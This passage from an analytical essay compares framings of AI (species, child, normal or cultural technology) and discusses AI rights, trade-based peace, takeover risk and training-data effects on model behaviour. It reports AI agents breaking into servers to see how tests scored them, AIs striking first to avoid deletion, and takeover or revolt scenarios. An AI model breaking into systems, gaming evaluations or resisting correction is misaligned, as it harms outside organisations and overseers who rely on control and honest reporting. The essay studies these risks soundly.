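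However, seizing one group's property frightens other owners only if they could plausibly belong to the next group targeted. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. In 1838 soldiers drove most of the remaining Cherokee west, while the settlers continued to enforce contracts and land titles among themselves. The settlers knew they weren't Cherokee, and AIs could probably tell themselves apart from humans as easily. Hanson's pensioner also has protections that humans might lack among AIs. He can often vote, and young workers have a reason to respect pensions because they expect to grow old. No AI expects to become an elderly human.

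One reader of *Prefer Law to Values* argued that markets had become fair only when people stopped the powerful from cheating. He thought Hanson's reliance on law might work among many AIs that competed with and checked each other, but not if one AI held all the power. Another reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, accepts that law can matter more than values when everyone wants things only for themselves, but points out that being able to trade with the world economy is worth far less than having a world economy devoted above all to pleasing you.

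### Rights for AIs as protection for humans

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a more detailed version of the legal argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. To make people safer, they propose giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their argument doesn't depend on AIs being conscious, and companies already have these rights without being conscious.

At present the law treats an AI as its owner's property. If an AGI had goals its company didn't want, the company could retrain or delete it, and the police would take the company's side if the AGI resisted. An AGI that expected this would have a reason to strike first, and people who expected it to strike would have a reason to attack even sooner. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters:

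| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets 1,000. Each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Some obvious legal remedies wouldn't help much. The threat of punishment would hardly deter an AGI that already expected its owner to delete it. A right not to be deleted would appeal to the AGI more, but people couldn't credibly promise to respect it forever, and they would lose whatever the AGI gained from it. A contract in which both sides agreed not to attack wouldn't help either, because the winner of a war would leave the loser no court to sue in.

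Salib and Goldstein think small contracts would work better. A hospital might give an AGI computing time to use as it liked in return for a new vaccine, and a court could enforce this bargain like any other. Each bargain would leave both sides slightly better off, and a war would end all future bargains, so as trade continued, peace would become worth much more than anything either side could seize.

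Suppose trade raises the payoff from peace from 3,000 to 10,000 each, and the other payoffs stay the same. Neither side now gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. If each side thinks the other will keep the peace with probability $q$, peace is the better choice when

$$10{,}000\,q > 5{,}000\,q + 1{,}000\,(1-q)$$

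which is true when $q$ is more than one in six. With the original payoff of 3,000, no value of $q$ would be high enough. On these invented numbers, trade would therefore make peace possible between sides that trusted each other only a little, but it wouldn't guarantee it.

Trade can protect humans only if both sides have something valuable to trade and could be harmed in a fight. Salib and Goldstein therefore limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, which they define broadly. People can switch off a weak AI, while a very powerful one might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They argue that AIs could stay in that moderate range for a long time, because people may remain useful even to AIs that are better than them at everything.

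### Comparative advantage

People could remain useful because of an economic principle called comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 medical diagnoses or 20 repairs, while a person can make one diagnosis or two repairs. The AI is better at both, but a repair takes it as long as five diagnoses, whereas a repair takes the person only half as long as a diagnosis. Both gain if the AI gives the person two diagnoses for each repair. In an hour, the person makes two repairs and gets four diagnoses instead of one. The AI gives up four diagnoses for the two repairs, when doing them itself would have meant giving up ten.

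But the example compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and the AI could also take the person's resources. Suppose the land and energy that support the person for that hour could instead run a robot that makes three repairs. The AI could take the land and energy and get three repairs without giving anything in return. It would then gain more from theft than from trade, though trade would still be better for it than having no dealings with the person.

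Yudkowsky makes this objection by pointing out that comparative advantage didn't stop people from sending horses to glue factories after cars arrived, because a horse's work could be worth less than its hay. It also didn't ensure that Europeans would gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land. The principle is that both sides can gain by trading their labour, given that both continue to exist. It doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on, or that its labour will be worth more to the stronger side than its land.

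Ignoring any concern it has for people, an AI would gain by leaving them their resources only if

$$g + k > r$$

where $g$ is what it gains by trading with them, $k$ is what it would cost to take their resources by force, and $r$ is what it could produce with those resources. In the example, the trade saves the AI six diagnoses, so $g$ is 6. The robot's three repairs would save it fifteen, so $r$ is 15. People would be safe only if taking their resources cost the AI more than nine diagnoses, whether through fighting, fines or punishment by other AIs.

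Greater ability would tend to reduce $g$, because the AI could build more robots instead of hiring people. It would also tend to reduce $k$, because the AI would meet less resistance, and increase $r$, because it could make better use of land. Law could keep $k$ high for longer, but only if someone strong enough to punish the AI were willing to do so for people's sake.

### When each protection would work

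Trade and law require almost nothing of an AI's values except that it respond sensibly to penalties and rewards. But they depend on a balance of power in which people, or other AIs acting on their behalf, can make theft leave the AI worse off than trade would. Slight concern can protect people who have no power of their own, but only if the AI values them as they are, at least a little. It is most likely to be enough when the AI is so secure that it gives up almost nothing by sparing them.

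Trade and law could therefore protect people while AIs still needed or feared them, and slight concern might protect them after one AI, or several at peace, had secured control. The most dangerous period would probably come in between, when AIs strong enough to ignore people were still fighting each other. Human labour might no longer be worth much, and an AI that delayed for a month to spare people could lose the war. People would then need AIs that cared about them a great deal, or that refused to harm them even to avoid defeat.

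Trade might also bring that period closer. Salib and Goldstein want contracts to let AIs acquire computing power gradually, without violence. But an AI that bought enough could eventually become powerful enough not to need contracts with people. Governments could limit how much AIs owned, though an AI might then have more to gain by force. Giving AIs the right to trade is therefore a better way to gain time than to protect people permanently.

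Neither trade nor law would do much for animals, since they can't own property or sign contracts. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as evidence that people rarely grant rights that go against their own interests, which is one reason they propose rights that also benefit the people who grant them. An AGI that respected human property because it benefited from doing so would let farmers keep their hens in cages. If the AGI had slight concern for weak beings in general, that concern might extend to the hens, but it would free them only if it cared more about them than about leaving farmers alone.

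## How the choice of description affects policy and the models themselves

Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property makes sense if an AGI is an agent with goals of its own, but it sounds absurd to someone who regards AI as a tool. Many disputes about AI policy likewise begin with a disagreement about what kind of thing AI is, before anyone considers a particular law.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to find out how a test was scoring them. Someone who thinks of AI as a second species would ask whether anyone could have shut the agents down. Someone who thinks of it as a child would ask what in their training taught them to cheat, and someone who thinks of it as a normal technology would ask whether Hugging Face can sue OpenAI. A fourth view is that AI is a cultural technology, meaning a way of storing and passing on what people know,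 like printing. Someone who holds that view might ask whose hacking expertise the agents drew on and who profits from it.

| Description | Policy it suggests | What it makes visible | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second species | Restrict who can build the most capable systems | People could lose control | Developers choose what to build and can change it |
| A child | Raise it well, then give it more freedom | Early training matters, and the AI may have interests | Companies copy, sell and delete AIs |
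| A normal technology | Make companies liable, and strengthen defences | People and companies are responsible for what AI does | An AI might help to build a more powerful one |
| A cultural technology | Protect the people and institutions that produce knowledge | AI depends on other people's work | The same system can act as well as inform |

The word "species" can make progress in AI sound like biological growth, which happens whether or not anyone chooses it. Unger and Narayanan argue against this determinism in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*. They think developers could put much more effort into systems that work with people, and they attribute the current emphasis on replacing workers partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science.

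Calling AI a child has odder legal consequences, because parents have duties to a child as well as responsibility for it, and their control ends when it grows up. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, even supports liberation and legal personhood for machine minds that its author would regard as conscious. It compares creating them to sharing the Earth with another human-like form of life, which people have not done since the Neanderthals died out, a discouraging precedent for the weaker side. The comparison with a child also breaks down in practice, since companies can make thousands of copies of an AI and rent them out, which parents can't do with a child.

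### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a separate species in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they only want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. The word still misleads people. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan for *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, remarked that something on the scale of electricity feels pretty abnormal.

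Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about power. Like those who trace human dominance to culture, they think people owe their power to knowledge and tools, so modern humans are in a sense already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology. They therefore think AI should be compared with a person who also has AI, rather than with an unaided person, and they doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than that person in most areas.

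Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing. More capable systems might gain more power, and people might then lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence generally doubt that anyone can keep such a system from gaining power, so they try to give it good values. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to keep it from gaining power. If they succeeded, it would matter much less whether an AGI shared human commitments, because people could still stop it.

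Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for controlling AI come mostly from ordinary engineering. A company can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, and make it stop automatically when something goes wrong. They also expect adoption to be slow enough for people to learn from mistakes. Factories took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

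"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a company would catch an AI that takes its instructions too literally long before putting it in charge of something important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored the traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the company would switch it off and redesign it. The paper gives self-driving cars as a real example. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence, while Waymo became the market leader.

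### The agents of 2026

The robot argument assumes that companies can try a system out where its mistakes do little harm, but a trial protects outsiders only if the company isolates it properly. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), three Anthropic models broke into the servers of three other organisations during testing. Anthropic disclosed this within days of OpenAI's report on Hugging Face.

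In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

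Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support part of their view. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. Known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, though Kapoor and Narayanan warn that more capable agents will need better ones. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they would spend additional money on controlling agents before improving the agents' values.

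Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, draws a much darker conclusion from the same attack. He says it unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, and that the main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks an uncontrolled swarm of AIs might try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed. He would probably slow AI development now.

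The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about what the agents' clumsiness shows. Kapoor and Narayanan take it as a sign that warnings will come before disasters, but people can only catch agents that leave traces, so the known cases would look clumsy even if some others weren't. On the other hand, Christiano's comparison leaves out large steps, since a student who breaks into the exam office to see the mark scheme is a long way from staging a coup.

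Narayanan and Kapoor offered their view as a description of AI, a prediction and a recommendation. Their prediction that companies would keep their systems under control has held up badly. Their recommendation that companies do so looks stronger than before, since the agents got out partly because companies neglected precautions that are normal for other dangerous technologies.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, acknowledges a further limit to describing AI as normal. He thinks the description is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AIs that repeatedly improve AI. The journalist Derek Thompson makes the same point about the alternative view by noting that cars changed the world but did not transform themselves into fighter jets. The condition is reasonable, but the two sides disagree most about whether such a discontinuity is coming, and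 calling AI normal doesn't help settle that.

### When the policies conflict

A government may have to decide whether companies can publish their most capable models for anyone to run. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making AI widely available, partly because having everyone depend on a few systems is dangerous. Computer worms spread so far in the 2000s, for example, because so many people used Microsoft Windows. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the same policy could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if they are wrong about AI.

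Let $p$ be the probability that they are wrong, $L_s$ the harm that publishing would then do, and $L_n$ the harm that restriction would do if they are right. Restricting the models is the better choice if

$$p\,L_s > (1-p)\,L_n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L_n}{L_n + L_s}$$

If publishing in the bad case would be fifty times as harmful as needless restriction, the threshold is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

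Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because nobody can supply $p$. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck, but there is no comparable basis for estimating the risk from AI. They also think restriction might itself make a catastrophe more likely, which would put even the sign of $L_s$ in doubt. These are good reasons to distrust any exact figure. But a government that refuses to estimate $p$ still has to allow publication or forbid it, and which choice is right depends on $p$.

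Their more useful suggestion is to start with policies that help under either description, such as early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. For example, Parliament can protect an engineer who reports that AI agents have escaped without first deciding whether AI is a species.

### AI as cultural technology

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans put forward the fourth description in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that large models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, let people use information that other people have gathered, and that we should not think of them mainly as intelligent agents. The price of copper sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about it, and a language model does something similar with a vast amount of text.

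On this view, a model is like a library, which can contain the Sermon on the Mount and *Mein Kampf* without believing either, so it is a mistake to ask whether the model shares human commitments. The policy questions are instead who owns the collection, whether writers can still earn a living, and whether everyone will end up reading the same summary. These questions are easy to forget in arguments about AI takeover, but they matter even if no takeover ever comes.

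The comparison with a library works less well for agents, which can break into other systems to find out how they will be graded. Defenders of the view could reply that bureaucracies and markets also do things that nobody inside them wants, yet nobody calls them a species. This is a good reply, but it makes the view less reassuring, because a bureaucracy that nobody can restrain can be extremely dangerous without having a mind. A system can also pass on human culture while pursuing its own goals, as schoolteachers do.

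### Is fear of AI a prejudice?

Hanson, who regards AIs as humanity's descendants, thinks people fear AIs for much the same reason that they fear foreigners. He says that those who worry about AI "other" the AIs, meaning that they treat them as outsiders to control, and that "hate" and "intolerance" are not overly strong words for the attitude. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge as follows:

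1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to kill people, overthrow governments and steal, and likelier to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. AIs are not in fact likelier to do or have any of these.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

Carlsmith notes that people such as Yudkowsky do care about AIs that can feel, and that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes to murder people and is about to gain power, parents may reasonably fear for their babies. Carlsmith adds that every ethical view draws lines somewhere, since it has to explain why someone may own a laptop but not a slave.

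The argument therefore depends on its second premise, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue for it enough. Hanson relies partly on AIs having to fit into human jobs and laws, but these might not give AIs human values or restrain them once they held most of the power.

Hanson's other reason for the premise is that future humans will be stranger than people expect. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries, and he thinks most of the change came from competition and chance, and little from reasoning. Even without AI, people ten generations from now might have values that would appal us. Anyone who wants to control AIs' values because they might appal us should then want to control their own descendants' values too.

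Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith takes the question seriously but answers that it is the wrong test, because almost any creature is glad that its makers didn't give it different values, even one that wants to fill the world with suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If someone could have explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might have been grateful that his successors abolished it. But Hanson can't easily make this argument, because he denies that reasoning did much to change people's values.

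Carlsmith nevertheless grants that there is something uncomfortable about trying to control what future minds will value, and he thinks people who work on AI should feel that discomfort. He also worries that humanity will get the treatment of digital minds "horribly wrong". He argues that choosing to create a person with one character rather than another isn't brainwashing, but that the charge is more serious for AI training because it changes a system that already exists.

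One way to tell prejudice against AI from caution is to ask whether the person would also fear a human in the same position. Someone who would refuse to let an unelected general run the power grid, with no way to dismiss him, can refuse an AI for the same reason. But anyone who would trust the general and not an AI with an equally good record and equally strong checks on its power would have to explain the difference.

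A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that Hanson also complains that people imagine all the AIs on one side. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined together, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. An AI that wanted to organise a revolt would also risk exposure each time it told another AI about it. This is a good objection to stories in which every AI joins automatically, but it is less reassuring about copies of one model with the same task, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

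### Whether metaphors change people's opinions

There is little evidence that words like "species" and "tool" sway the public, though many writers assume they do. In 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report about crime in an imaginary city. People who read that crime was a beast preying on the city were more likely to suggest extra policing, while those who read that it was a virus infecting the city were more likely to suggest social reforms. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2014 and found no such effect, so the effect may be small or depend on the exact wording.

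In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues told readers about a picture made with AI and described the program as either a tool or an agent. The wording changed how readers divided responsibility for the picture. A similar effect on a jury could matter a great deal to a company whose AI agent had broken into someone's servers. But judging a picture is different from voting on a law, and these studies don't show that a frightening metaphor makes people support a ban on AI.

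### Stories that come true

Descriptions of AI can also affect AI models, because the models are trained on them. The training text includes stories about HAL 9000 and research papers about AIs that deceive their makers. According to the persona account, if most of the AIs in that text betray people, the Assistant is more likely to be a villain before post-training begins.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which looked like news articles, lectures, research papers and film plots. AIs behaved badly in the third version's documents and well in the fourth's.

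The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left the situations in the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

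| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents hadn't covered. The evidence that stories of hostile AI do harm is weaker. Adding more of them raised the rate of bad choices by six points in the situations they covered and not at all elsewhere. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter also took out most neutral discussion, so the loss of hostile portrayals may not explain the whole improvement.

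All four versions then went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose badly 34% of the time, and the version with good examples 9%. Surprisingly, the version trained on extra stories about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that many examples of bad behaviour in pretraining may give later training a clearer target. But the harm lasted when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining.

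A developer could use the good examples without much extra training or loss of general ability. Adding them only at the very end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with 15.2% bad choices after post-training compared with 13.2%. The models' average scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

But these were small models that chose between two written answers and didn't have to carry out a plan. The researchers didn't use the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on, and they couldn't afford to repeat each training run to see how much the results varied by chance. The good examples also didn't prevent a model from turning broadly malicious after later training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, as happened with the insecure code. In terms of the four degrees, the models learned what a good AI is supposed to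 choose, and chose it when asked. The results don't show whether they would care, or whether they would keep to those choices if they had real power.

The results also don't suggest that people should stop writing about dangerous AI. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and many of the good examples described an AI that considered the bad option and explained its reasons for rejecting it. People also need such writing to warn them about the dangers.

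### What companies tell their models

Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution by Askell and colleagues, so the constitution's description of Claude is partly an attempt to shape Claude. It calls Claude a new kind of entity that doesn't need to resemble the AIs in stories. It also says that humans made Claude and that the record of human civilisation shaped it deeply, so Claude doesn't need to feel like an outsider or see humans and AIs as two opposing camps. The constitution thus rejects the idea that Claude is a rival species, without claiming that Claude is human.

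Suleyman once called AI a digital species, but in his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he urged companies to avoid building AIs that seem conscious. He worries that people will otherwise start to campaign for the AIs' rights. Altman, similarly, later came to prefer tools over "entities".

If the experiments with small models are a guide, the choice of description might affect how AIs behave. An AI that learns it belongs to human civilisation might have more reason to protect it, or might expect a share in running it. An AI that learns it is only a tool might never ask for power, but might also see no reason to refuse an owner who wanted to misuse it. It would be worth testing this by training otherwise identical models on each description.

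### Useful to train on, or true

Descriptions of AI can help make themselves true, just as a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by frightening depositors into taking their money out. But the effect is usually only partial. After training on millions of documents in which AIs made the right choice, the best model in Tice and colleagues' experiment still made the wrong one 9% of the time. An engineer who believed those documents might switch off monitoring that the model still needed.

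Developers therefore have a reason to show a model hopeful examples while giving their own engineers an unflattering account of what it does. This is risky because a capable model may eventually read that account, and could reasonably stop trusting people who taught it things they knew were false. Developers can avoid much of this problem by writing about how an AI should or could behave instead of claiming that AIs always behave that way. For example, Anthropic can honestly tell Claude that it needn't see humans as an opposing camp, even if nobody knows yet how Claude will see them.

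Training a model on a description also makes the model's own statements unreliable evidence for that description. Claude might say it feels at home in human civilisation because it does, or because Anthropic trained it on a document that encouraged it to. If another company trained a model to call itself a tool, the model would do so even if it had interests of its own.
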